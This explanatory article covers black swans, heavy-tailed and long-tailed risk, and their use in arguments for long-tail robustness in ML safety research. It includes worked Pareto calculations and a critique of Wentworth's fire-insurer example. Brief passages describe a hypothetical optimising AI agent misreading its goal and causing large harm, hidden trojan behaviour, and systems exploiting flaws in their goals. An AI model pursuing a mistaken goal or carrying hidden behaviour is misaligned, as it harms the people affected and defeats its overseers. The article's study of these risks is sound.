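# Black swans and heavy-tailed risk as a reason to make machine learning robust to rare events

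## What do "black swan", "heavy tail" and "long tail" mean?

A black swan is an event with a large effect that its observer had not considered possible or likely, and that people often call predictable once it has happened. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader, gave the term this meaning in his books, which cover finance and history. Since 2021, some researchers in machine learning safety have combined his idea with the statistics of very large losses to argue that developers should test their models against rare and extreme events. A machine learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The argument and the objections to it depend on a few terms that writers use loosely and sometimes interchangeably.

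### Taleb's black swan

Europeans had seen only white swans and believed that all swans were white, until travellers to Australia found black ones. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) uses "black swan" for an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and after it happens, people construct explanations that make it seem predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet, so a black swan need not be a disaster.

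Taleb's black swans must have a large impact, whereas in the old logical puzzle about induction any exception counts, however harmless. In his account, people fail to learn from black swans because they explain them after the fact. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he complains, people drew precise lessons about Islamist terrorists and tall buildings but missed the general lesson that some events are largely unpredictable. He compares them to the French planners who fortified the route of the previous German invasion, only for Hitler's army to go around the wall. He advises people to stop forecasting such events and to become robust to them, or even to gain from them, which he later called being antifragile.

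Whether an event is a black swan depends on who is observing it and what that person knew at the time. A footnote in the prologue to the 2010 second edition, *On the Plumage of Birds* (online at Taleb's own website, Fooled by Randomness), calls the search for an "objective" black swan the most severe misreading of the idea. It gives the example of the 2001 attacks, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) uses the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day adds to the turkey's statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, until it is slaughtered on day 1,001. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) calls the same event a white swan for the butcher.

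The definition is somewhat loose. The prologue first requires that nothing in the past point to the event, then sums up this attribute as "rarity", which is a much weaker condition because people can expect a rare event, prepare for it and even roughly estimate its probability.

### Heavy tails and the Pareto law

The harm a surprise can do depends on how large a single event can be. Taleb divides the world into two imaginary countries: Mediocristan, where no single observation can change the total much, and Extremistan, where one observation can make up nearly all of it. Western Oregon University's *Taleb's Concepts of Mediocristan and Extremistan* quotes his illustration. If the heaviest person who could possibly exist joined a thousand random people in a stadium, that person would account for about 0.6% of their combined weight. If Bill Gates joined them instead, with a fortune that Taleb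 puts at about $80 billion, he would own 99.9% of their combined wealth.

The two countries also differ in how an extreme total comes about. If two people's heights total 4.1 metres, Taleb points out, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If two people's wealth totals $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. Under the normal distribution (the bell curve), two separate deviations of three standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, are about 1,800 times as probable as one deviation of six. In Extremistan, one large deviation is more likely than two of half the size, so ruin tends to come from a single event.

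Statisticians have turned this into a formal test. A distribution of losses is "subexponential" if, for very large x, the chance that the sum of several independent losses exceeds x is practically the same as the chance that the largest of them exceeds x on its own. Losses of that sort have a heavy tail: very large ones are common enough that a few can dominate the total. The simplest example, and the one that most of the literature uses, is the Pareto law:

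P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here X is the size of a loss, m is the smallest loss, and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x always multiplies the probability by the same factor, 2^(−α). With α = 1.5, a loss above $2 million is about 35% as likely as one above $1 million, and the same ratio holds for $2 billion and $1 billion. Under the bell curve, by contrast, doubling x from three standard deviations to six divides the probability by more than a million.

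Notation varies. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index, so its value of about 2.1 for the largest American fortunes corresponds to a tail index of about 1.1.

The mean loss under the Pareto law is αm/(α − 1), but only if α is greater than 1. At α = 1 or below, the integral that defines the mean grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. In a record of n losses, the largest should be near the size that a loss exceeds with probability 1/n, which is m × n^(1/α). With α = 0.5, that is m × n². The largest of 100 losses is then about 10,000 times m, and by itself adds 100 × m to the average. The largest of 10,000 losses is about 100 million times m and adds 10,000 × m. The average therefore keeps rising as the record grows, instead of settling. Any finite record still has an average,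 as Newman observes, but it does not reliably predict the average of the next record.

The variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is finite only if α exceeds 2. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives both this threshold and the one for the mean. When α is between 1 and 2, an average exists, but the usual margin of error does not apply because it depends on the variance, and the observed average approaches the true one slowly. With α = 1.5, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many observations, compared with a hundred times as many for a quantity with finite variance.

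How much of the total do the few largest losses account for? The largest fraction p of losses are those above x = m × p^(−1/α). The share of the total that lies above any x is (m/x)^(α−1), provided that the mean is finite. Substituting the one into the other gives

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

and for the largest 1% of losses this is 0.01^(1 − 1/α).

| Tail index α | Mean loss | Variance | Share of the total due to the largest 1% |
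|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | approaches 100% as the record grows |
| 1.1 | 11 × m | infinite | about 66% |
| 1.5 | 3 × m | infinite | about 22% |
| 3 | 1.5 × m | finite | about 5% |

The label "heavy-tailed" is therefore not very informative without a tail index. At α = 3, the largest 1% of losses make up no more of the total than they would under an exponential distribution, a standard thin-tailed model, where they make up about 5.6%. The two distributions differ markedly only for much rarer events.

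*Tail Events and Black Swans*, from the AI Safety Book textbook, uses "long-tailed" to mean heavy-tailed. Its example is wildfires, which it contrasts with shark attacks. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attack accounts for a small part of all victims, and the order of magnitude of the next attack's toll is easy to guess. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a small fire can grow enormously. A few fires may do most of the damage, and even the best guess about the damage from the next one may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

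Wildfire measurements support this. Didier Sornette's *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) reproduces four records from the United States and Australia that fit a power law with an index of about 0.3 to 0.5. If that power law held at all sizes, the average fire would be infinitely large. But forests are finite, and Newman, who plots fires on US federal land between 1986 and 1996, places them among the quantities that do not follow a pure power law. Their sizes span six orders of magnitude, though the curve may fall off at the largest sizes. These findings are compatible because a power law can hold over a wide range while the largest fire that the land allows determines the average. An "infinite mean" in this literature is best read as a warning that the average depends on events near the maximum possible size, which the record may not yet contain.

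### Three ideas that writers run together

"Heavy tail" describes the sizes of losses. A "long tail" is a very large number of kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of cases. Whether an event is a "black swan" depends on what somebody knows. Writers don't always keep these meanings separate. Taleb avoids both "heavy tails" and "long tails" because he finds them ambiguous, and prefers "thick" or "fat" tails. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) applies "long tail" to both odd road signs and the 2008 financial crisis.

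Stop signs illustrate a long tail of situations. A stop sign is normally a red octagon on a pole, but it may also lean, be half hidden, or appear as lights on an LED panel. A driver should disregard some stop signs, such as one on a shirt, on the side of a bus, on an open gate, or upside down in the hand of a traffic officer. None of these variants is common, and a list of them has no obvious end.

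Each of the three ideas can occur without the others. Surnames, for example, have a long tail. By Newman's figures, about 75% of Americans have one of the 15,000 most common surnames, and the other quarter share the rest of an estimated 1.5 million. A program that reads names off forms will keep encountering rare ones and will get some wrong. But each mistake spoils only one form, so none does far more harm than the rest, as it could with a heavy tail. The people who run the program also expect rare names, so these are not black swans.

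For a fire service, wildfires are an example of a heavy tail by itself. They are one familiar kind of event, and the service knows that some grow huge, but not which ones or when.

The turkey example involves a surprise but neither kind of tail. The turkey's thousand days were all alike, so there was no long tail of situations. Its death was a large loss to the turkey, but the loss was capped at one life, so there was no heavy tail of losses. The surprise came from the turkey's mistaken model of the farmer. Taleb stresses that black swans come from incomplete knowledge and that fat tails only make their consequences worse.

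In practice, the three make one another worse. When situations have a long tail, any record will lack some of them, so an event can come as a surprise. When losses have a heavy tail, a single missing event can outweigh everything on the record. Heavy tails can also make a record look misleadingly calm. In a normal distribution, about 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average. Taleb notes that this share rises to between 75% and 95% as tails fatten in the way seen in financial markets. Someone who judges such a process by its ordinary days therefore sees less variation than under a normal distribution.

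### Grey swans and dragon-kings

Grey swans are rare, extreme events whose kind is known in advance, though the data may not contain a single case. A great earthquake is a grey swan for a city that stands on a known fault but has only ever had tremors. Grey swans fall between risks so frequent that an insurer can price them from experience, such as broken windscreens, and events that nobody had thought of.

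Whether an event is a black or grey swan also depends on the observer's statistical model. Taleb recalls that in August 2007 The Wall Street Journal quoted a financial economist who was surprised by a string of market events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Nobody has 10,000 years of market data, so the figure must have come from a model. To an analyst who used a power law, the same events could have been grey swans. Once someone describes a black swan, it becomes a grey swan for that person. The distinction matters for testing because an engineer can describe a grey swan in advance and build a test around it.

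Sornette, of ETH Zurich, adds "dragon-kings", extremes larger than the power law for the other events would suggest. They are larger because mechanisms of their own, such as self-reinforcing selling in a market crash, amplify them, and these mechanisms leave partly readable warning signs. *Prediction* (2010) presents the concept as a direct rebuttal of the black swan view, and *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) repeats the case for financial markets. On Taleb's definition, however, a crash that one forecaster saw coming can still be a black swan for everyone who did not.

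### Training data, shifts and benchmarks

Suppose a model learns to recognise road signs from a million labelled photographs. The training distribution is the mix of scenes those photographs come from, meaning which kinds of scene occur and how often. If the photographers worked by day in dry weather, the mix will contain many sunlit stop signs and almost no snow-covered ones. Developers normally test the model on other photographs from the same mix, which they kept out of training, so a high score is evidence of how well the model does on that mix but little evidence of how it would do on a different one.

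Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Sometimes only the proportions change, as when a car company starts selling in a snowier country. Sometimes a new kind of input appears, such as the first LED stop sign. Sometimes the input looks the same but the right response differs, as with the stop sign on the side of the bus. A shift need not surprise people, since the training photographs may contain no snow even though every engineer on the project knows about it.

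A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an agreed scoring method, so that researchers can compare models on equal terms. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of cases a model gets right, which counts a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. A benchmark can also miss rare cases. If its makers take 1,000 random scenes from ordinary traffic, and an oddity occurs once in 10,000 scenes, the chance of including even one example is a little under 10%. Researchers who care about rare cases therefore have to collect them on purpose or simulate them.

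Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those of its training, and long-tail robustness is that ability on rare, unusual or extreme inputs. A stress test puts a system under deliberately extreme conditions to find out where it breaks. Hendrycks and colleagues say robustness research aims for models that are "resilient to adversaries, unusual situations, and Black Swan events". Adversaries here are people who craft inputs to fool a model. A researcher can prepare a model for the long tail by, for example, photographing a strange stop sign and adding it to a benchmark, but nobody can do this for an event that no one has thought of, so the same work may not serve for both the long tail and black swans.

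## How did these ideas enter machine learning safety, and what is the argument?

Machine learning researchers already had benchmarks for testing models on unfamiliar data, such as corrupted images, when Hendrycks and colleagues from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI published their 2021 agenda. Robustness was also among the themes of a list of safety problems that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published in 2016. The 2021 agenda gave a new reason for the work. It cited four works by Taleb and put "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness" first on its list of research problems.

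"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, monitoring identifies hazards, alignment gives systems goals that match human values, and systemic safety deals with hazards in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks on the software around a model. The paper argues that this research should begin early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development.

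### The 2021 agenda

The paper's main evidence comes from driving. It lists odd stop signs and notes, citing a 2021 Tesla presentation, that models trained on petabytes of driving data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) still failed in rare road scenes. The paper treats these failures as only a preview of what systems will face in more complicated settings. It also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs worsened a sudden fall in share prices, to show that computers can create extreme events as well as fail when they occur.

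The agenda sets the standard above human performance, on the grounds that groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, so a system that only matched people would cope badly too. Human-level robustness would be enough for the stop-sign examples, since nearly any driver can tell that a stop sign on a shirt does not apply. In a financial crisis or a pandemic, however, experts disagree about the right response even after they have recognised the situation.

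"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" predicts that future systems will work in larger and more closely connected settings with more feedback loops, and that this will lead to more extreme events. It cites Michael Mitzenmacher's history of the mathematical processes that generate power laws and similar distributions. This support is theoretical, since feedback is one known way to produce very large events, but the paper gives no data on whether AI has made such events more common.

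They argue that commercial incentives cover only part of the problem. A company gains from making its product work in the situations its customers often meet, but systems "tend not to be incentivized nor designed for long tail events outside prior experience". The agenda gives no example at that point, but elsewhere it describes how Boeing, hurrying to keep pace with a competitor, built the 737 MAX with unsafe design choices. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

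They add that black swans are "inevitable", citing a 1998 guide to the social side of strengthening buildings against earthquakes. But an earthquake in a known seismic zone is a grey swan, so the analogy is a good argument for preparing for rare events of a known kind and a weaker one for preparing a model for events nobody has imagined.

The agenda first proposes new tests. Researchers could build benchmarks from unusual and extreme distribution shifts, including ones that people find hard, and look for the point where a system fails. When real examples of rare events are scarce, simulations could reproduce their structure. The agenda recommends "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones. Both terms come from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who used "wild" for randomness in which a few values can dominate the total, as in Taleb's Extremistan. The agenda uses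 the word differently, since a large drop in accuracy means many mistakes but not necessarily a very harmful one.

Other proposals concern systems that act rather than only label pictures. These systems can make what the paper calls "competent errors", in which they skilfully carry out the wrong routine, as when a digital assistant books a flight to the wrong city. Researchers could also build simulated worlds in which random shocks permanently change the surroundings, or in which a system's outputs alter the situation it faces next. For example, a simulated delivery fleet might permanently lose access to a bridge halfway through a test and have to replan every later route.

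The paper also suggests training models on highly unusual data and using data augmentation, which means altering existing examples to make new ones. It argues that the more strange situations a model has experienced, the more robust it can be. Because "not everything can be anticipated during training", it also proposes models that keep adapting after deployment and improve from new experience, citing Taleb's book *Antifragile*. Such models would need a defence against people who deliberately feed them harmful data. Unlike benchmarks, adaptation doesn't require anyone to foresee the event, but it only works if the first failure isn't fatal.

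In an appendix, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" rates each research problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability, with up to three points for each. Black swans and tail risks get two points on all three. Anomaly detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs or behaviour, gets three for importance and three for tractability. Another table marks work on black swan robustness as helping against unknown unknowns. The only support for this is the paper's general argument about experience of strange situations.

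### What Hendrycks told AI safety researchers

The agenda addressed the whole machine learning profession and deliberately left some of its reasons implicit. Hendrycks, a co-author, explained them in the Alignment Newsletter issue *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, where he wrote both the summary of the paper and the opinion on it. He says the paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hinted at existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because such language would put off many academics. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety.

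He argues for work on black swans partly on the grounds that a system can hardly be safe without being highly reliable. Reliability may lag behind ability, he says, even in systems that outperform people in important ways. His example in the Alignment Newsletter is MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset of handwritten digits. Models had mastered its typical digits, but nobody had built a classifier that was reliable on atypical ones.

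Hendrycks is more worried about agents that optimise, meaning systems that search for the actions that best achieve a goal. If a novel or extreme event makes such an agent unreliable, it could start "heavily optimizing the wrong thing". A misread stop sign causes one crash, but an agent that mistakes its goal in an unfamiliar situation could cause very large harm because it is still good at planning. This is a hypothesis about systems much more powerful than those of 2021, and Hendrycks limits it to models that are "sufficiently powerful".

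Hendrycks also calls the problem a simpler step towards adversarial robustness, the ability to resist inputs designed to fool a model. An adversary searches for a model's weaknesses, while rare events expose them only by chance, so a model that fails by accident will probably also fail under attack. The agenda also includes the opposite hope, that defences against deliberate worst cases may help with accidental ones. The two ideas are compatible, but if the second is right, there is less need for separate work on rare events.

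### The risk equation and the turn to detection

The following year, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, placed robustness in a scheme from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

In the equation, hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is, exposure is how much people or things come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the risk of leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the equation is not meant for calculation. An early version appeared in a footnote to the 2021 agenda, with a wet floor as the example.

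In this scheme, robustness research lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous. Systemic safety can lower all three. If a driving program can't read snow-covered signs, for example, its developers can train it on more snow scenes, which lowers its vulnerability, or have the car refuse to drive in snow, which lowers its exposure. The second option may be cheaper and more certain to work. Robustness has a clear role in the equation, but no priority over the other ways of reducing risk.

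Black swans also fit the equation poorly. The equation describes the risk from one hazard, and Hendrycks and Mazeika obtain a total by weighting each hazard by its probability. That sum cannot include a hazard nobody has thought of. They still include black swans among the things that robustness research should help systems withstand, and they cite COVID-19 as a reason not to ignore rare but severe risks.

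They then extend the equation by dividing the risk by the "ability to cope", meaning the ability to recover from an accident. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, which would make the risk limitless. This argument differs from the one about heavy tails, which relies on a claim about how often losses of each size occur. Data could in principle confirm or refute that claim. The argument about coping depends on a single loss that nobody could recover from, however the other losses are distributed.

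The emphasis changed again in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. Its robustness section still mentions "abnormal, unforeseen, unusual, highly impactful, or adversarial events" in the introduction, but the only research problem it lists is adversarial robustness. Unknown unknowns and unexpected rare events are now listed under anomaly detection, as part of monitoring.

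The post gives no reason for the change. In terms of the equation, the work on surprises has moved from vulnerability to exposure, which is less demanding for the model. It only has to detect that an event is unfamiliar and hand over to a person or a cautious fallback, rather than act correctly during the event. The change also matches the 2021 scores, which already ranked anomaly detection above black swan robustness. But detection has proved hard too. Hendrycks and his co-author lowered its tractability score from three points to two and judged progress to be even slower than in adversarial robustness.

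### The textbook

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) gives the fullest treatment. It defines a black swan as "a tail event that was largely unpredictable to most people before it happened". COVID-19 counts as one, although epidemiologists had warned several governments for years that they were unprepared. To those epidemiologists, the pandemic was a grey swan. This definition is looser than one that requires an event to surprise everyone. It makes preparation easier to argue for, because someone often sees such an event coming and can describe it to others.

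Hendrycks concedes that no specific defence is possible against events whose form nobody can predict. He also doubts that cost-benefit analysis can deal with them, and gives the example of a lottery in which a player loses $10,000 with a probability of 0.1% and otherwise wins $15. The bet is worth about $5 on average. If the chance of losing is 0.3% instead, the player loses about $15 on average. An error of 0.2 percentage points therefore reverses the decision, and nobody knows the probability of a black swan that precisely.

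He warns against delay for a similar reason. In a heavy-tailed setting, most new observations are of small events, which reveal little about large ones. Waiting for better data therefore prolongs the danger without much reducing the uncertainty. He concludes that society should invest now in robustness, monitoring and control.

Hendrycks proposes some warning signs of heavy-tailed risk and thinks that AI could show all of them. Highly connected systems let one failure set off others, complex systems develop in ways that people don't foresee, and new systems haven't existed long enough for their rare failures to appear. The point about connection is the most informative because it describes a way for a small error to grow. Newness is a reason not to take comfort from a clean record, but it doesn't show that the losses have a heavy tail, since any recent invention is new, including many that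 could never do much damage.

The practical advice has changed considerably since 2021. The textbook's section on robustness covers adversarial attacks, hidden "trojan" behaviour and systems that exploit flaws in their goals, but not rare natural situations. The stress tests in its pages on black swans are dry runs of hypothetical scenarios, which Hendrycks recommends along with brainstorming, watching for emerging threats and "red teams" that try to sabotage a system. He also recommends slower deployment and giving AI systems no more power than their tasks require. Much of this advice is for the people who run AI systems, whereas the 2021 proposals were mainly about changing the models.

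### Agendas of 2025 and 2026

Later authors have used these ideas selectively. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, sorts work by eight types of risk. It lists a benchmark of corrupted images and a baseline method for detecting unfamiliar inputs under "noise and outliers". Both match earlier work that Hendrycks co-wrote and the 2021 agenda cites. The plain label fits these experiments well, which suggests that robustness research can proceed without a theory of black swans.

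Black swans are central to *Position* (2025), which argues that AI safety should embrace "an antifragile perspective". The paper describes the world as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model made up of states, actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and rewards. It uses two such models, one for the real environment and one for what a research group, a company or a wider community believes about it. A black swan occurs when a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that looks nearly optimal in the believed world performs very differently in the real one. The paper calls this difference the "robustness gap".

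The formal definition keeps Taleb's point that a black swan depends on what the observer believes. It drops his requirement of rarity, because a false belief about an everyday event could produce an equally large gap. It also doesn't specify how losses are distributed. It therefore covers mistaken beliefs in general, including but not limited to those that come from rare events.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) keeps the statistical half of the rationale. It argues that an excellent average score can hide rare, severe failures, so when losses have a fat tail, the mean is the wrong thing to report and alignment research must "bound the probability and magnitude of worst-case outcomes". The paper's model is nuclear regulation, which requires several layers of defence and regular checks of the assumptions behind a safety case. The paper also considers adversaries,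 whom nuclear engineers largely do not face, and recommends scepticism even towards tests that a system appears to pass. A high score on a robustness benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the 2021 agenda might suggest.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for long-tail robustness as safety work can be put together from these documents as follows:

1. The harm done by deployed AI systems is heavy-tailed, so a few events can account for much of the total.
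2. The largest harms come from rare or novel situations.
3. Ordinary training data and commercial incentives do not cover those situations.
4. Benchmarks of extreme cases can measure how well models withstand them and can help researchers to improve the models.
5. Research of this kind therefore deserves priority as safety work.

The 2021 agenda leaves the claim of heavy-tailed harm (1) mostly implicit. Hendrycks and colleagues call stop signs "long tailed", which describes situations, and rare events "extremely impactful", which describes losses. They don't show that a long tail of situations produces a heavy tail of losses. The textbook says that harm from AI could be heavy-tailed, and the 2026 paper treats fat tails as part of the problem facing alignment research. Neither the agenda nor the textbook's discussion of tail events estimates a tail index for harm from AI.

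The authors come closer to stating that the worst harms arise in rare or novel situations (2), and Hendrycks's account of the misdirected optimiser gives a possible mechanism. But in their own agenda they write that some online platforms, which maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment, unintentionally addicted many users. This is a counterexample, because the harm came from the systems' ordinary daily operation. Someone could accept that a few events dominate total harm and still deny that those events begin with an unfamiliar input.

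Hendrycks and colleagues state that training and incentives leave gaps (3). Their evidence about training comes from the driving models, but it dates from 2021 and covers only one kind of task. Their claim about incentives relies more on plausibility. The textbook describes a mechanism that the agenda does not include, the "preparedness paradox", in which a precaution prevents a disaster and people conclude that the precaution was a waste because they see no disaster. A company that expects no credit for preventing rare failures has less reason to pay for prevention.

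The agenda also explicitly expresses the hope that benchmarks will help (4), saying that researchers "could improve ML systems to withstand Black Swans" with such tests. This depends on the unstated assumption that practice on extreme situations people have invented will carry over to situations nobody has invented. The assumption is modest for grey swans, because the test and the event are of the same kind. For true black swans, the argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, which is harder to defend because the textbook acknowledges that specific defences are impossible.

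Priority (5) requires a comparison with other safety work, which the first four claims do not include. Even if all four are true, an hour of work on long-tail robustness might reduce risk less than an hour on anomaly detection or on keeping unreliable systems out of dangerous jobs. The 2021 authors scored research problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability, and anomaly detection came out ahead of long-tail robustness. They call the scores a rough sketch and advise against everyone acting on them at once, since a neglected problem would then soon be overcrowded.

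## If harm is heavy-tailed, does it follow that rare cases deserve special effort?

Whether heavy-tailed harm justifies special effort on rare events depends mainly on how heavy the tail is and how large a single loss can get. For some heavy-tailed losses, a few events do most of the damage, so safety work should go to those events. For others, developers could remove nearly all of the expected harm by fixing ordinary failures and ignoring the extremes.

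### The fire insurer

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020) that nobody can deal with long-tailed risks by fixing problems as they come up. He uses "long tails" for both heavy-tailed losses and long lists of rare situations. His example of a heavy tail is a fire insurance company with monthly revenue of $2.5 million. Claims are low in most months, but they reach $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once in ten years. In general, they reach about N million dollars every N^1.5 months. Ignoring bankruptcy law, Wentworth gives the company's expected monthly profit as minus infinity.

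His reasoning concerns the probability density of losses, which describes how concentrated the probability is around each loss size x. Under a Pareto law, the density is proportional to x^(−k), where k = α + 1 and α is the tail index. If k is between 1 and 2, α is below 1 and the expected loss is infinite.

After each big fire, the company now finds a way to prevent that kind from happening again. Fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so this work does nothing to prevent the fire that comes once a century. After a few decades, the $5 million and $25 million claims have almost disappeared, and the company has eliminated 95% of its fires. Its expected profit is still minus infinity, because an infinite loss reduced by a finite amount is still infinite. Wentworth adds that the company may even be worse off, since it has lost the "warning bells" of fires that were large but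 survivable.

One commenter asked why small fires would warn anybody about a supervolcano, since the two are unrelated. There is a tension in the example, because small fires are most informative about large ones when they share causes, and in that case preventing small fires should also prevent some large ones.

The example's figures also don't produce the infinite loss. Suppose that claims exceed N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, for N of 1 or more. Then α is 1.5, k is 2.5, and claims average $3 million a month. The company's expected loss is finite, at half a million dollars a month. If it prevents every claim up to $25 million, expected claims fall to $0.6 million a month and it makes an average profit of $1.9 million. Fixing fires as they came up would therefore have made the business profitable on average, although one claim larger than its reserves could still ruin it. For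 the expected loss to be infinite, 1.5 has to be the value of k, which makes α 0.5. Claims above $25 million would then arrive every five months instead of every ten years.

### What a cap on losses changes

Several commenters objected that no insurer can lose an infinite amount. One supposed that all the buildings the company covers are together worth $10 billion. On Wentworth's schedule, a claim of that size comes once in a million months, or about 83,000 years. Another pointed out that policy limits cap the company's losses, even if every claim so far fits a power law perfectly. A good fit to past claims is therefore no evidence that the law holds for much larger ones.

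A cap on claims makes the expected loss finite, but not necessarily small. If the rule holds from $1 million upwards, average claims under a $10 billion cap are about $2.98 million a month with α at 1.5 and about $199 million with α at 0.5. Both exceed the company's revenue, so under these assumptions the first commenter was wrong to conclude that the capped company would be profitable.

For deciding where to work, it is more useful to know how much of the expected loss comes from common events. Suppose that losses range from 1 to a cap C, with a density proportional to x^(−k) in between. The share of the expected loss that comes from events smaller than x is

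(x^(2−k) − 1) / (C^(2−k) − 1)

or ln x / ln C when k is exactly 2. The table assumes that developers prevent every event below 1,000 and leave the larger ones untouched.

| k | α | Events prevented (cap of 1 million) | Expected loss removed, cap of 10,000 | Expected loss removed, cap of 1 million | Expected loss removed, cap of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 97% | 31% | 3% | 0.1% |
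| 2 | 1 | 99.9% | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 99.997% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

With a cap of 1 million, Wentworth's conclusion holds if k is 1.5, since preventing 97% of events removes only 3% of the expected loss. If k is 2.5, the tail is still heavy, but preventing the same events removes 97% of the expected loss, so there is little reason to concentrate on the extremes.

Estimates of the tail exponent from real data can be too imprecise to show whether rare cases deserve special effort. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites a study that puts the exponent for earthquake losses between 0.6 and 1.5. With losses capped at 1 million, preventing every event below 1,000 would remove about 6% of the expected loss if the exponent is 0.6 and 97% if it is 1.5.

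When k is below 2, the expected loss also depends heavily on where the cap is set. Chen and Wang acknowledge that the amount of money in the world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They warn that adding a cap can give "varying or even misleading results". At k = 1.5, an analyst who sets a high cap at twice its true value will overestimate the expected loss by about 40%.

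At k = 2 the cap matters much less. The St. Petersburg lottery, a game that Chen and Wang discuss, illustrates this. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The expected payout is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the bank can pay at most 2^30 dollars, a little over $1 billion, the expected payout drops to $31, and doubling the bank's funds adds only $1.

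The table also assumes that prevention has no effect above 1,000. But a repair that removes a cause shared by small and large failures makes failures of every size less frequent. If it halves the number at every size, it halves the expected loss, whatever the exponent and the cap. Work on common failures therefore misses most of the risk only if large failures have separate causes and the tail is heavy enough.

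### Many corner cases instead of one huge event

Wentworth conceded much of this in his replies. He wrote that most long-tail problems come from large numbers of unrelated corner cases rather than from black swans, because "magnitude of events is bounded". Each corner case is rare and has significant but limited consequences. He made an exception for existential risk, where the size of a single event is what matters. For most purposes, then, his argument is about a long tail of situations, and the fire insurer is a poor model for it.

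His example of corner cases is a self-driving car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. If the car has 100 subsystems and problems can arise from any six of them interacting, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, places for things to go wrong. But this counts each set of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets, which is still far too many for engineers to repair one at a time. A commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. The commenter thought real failures at this level of safety look simpler, such as the software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

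In an earlier post, *Value of the Long Tail*, Wentworth estimates that such a car would have less than 10%, and perhaps less than 1%, of the value of a fully self-driving one, because somebody still has to sit at the wheel. He had seen the same problem at a mortgage startup, where about 90% of the conditions for approving a loan were fairly easy to automate, but most loans had some oddity, such as income from alimony, a roof repair in progress or a former spouse on the title. If there are 100 independent oddities and each affects 1% of loans, 63% of loans have at least one.

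In cases like these, rare situations deserve effort because together they are common. Taleb's warnings about unreliable averages apply much less here, because no single mistake can dominate the total and developers can estimate the harm by ordinary sampling. The best remedy also differs, because fixing oddities one at a time achieves little. If 10,000 oddities each occur on one trip in a million and together spoil 1% of trips, fixing 100 of them lowers the failure rate only to 0.99%. A method that copes with unfamiliar situations in general could prevent far more failures, and this is a better argument for robustness research than the infinite loss.

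### Mistakes and misdirected goals

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, told Wentworth in the comments that he pictured thresholds of reliability instead of a power law. For example, he would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save his work. Once a product's failure rate drops below some threshold, people start buying it, and the revenue pays for further improvement. In his invented example, a product might win 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.01% and 99% at 0.001%. He thought that reaching the threshold usually takes more work than people expect, but that testing and repair can achieve it in some fields.

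He pointed out that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth agreed, but said that their software is full of bugs and that the companies can tolerate that. If even one in a hundred of those bugs had killed somebody, he argued, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business. He contrasted them with Knight Capital, a trading firm that a single faulty software deployment ruined in 45 minutes.

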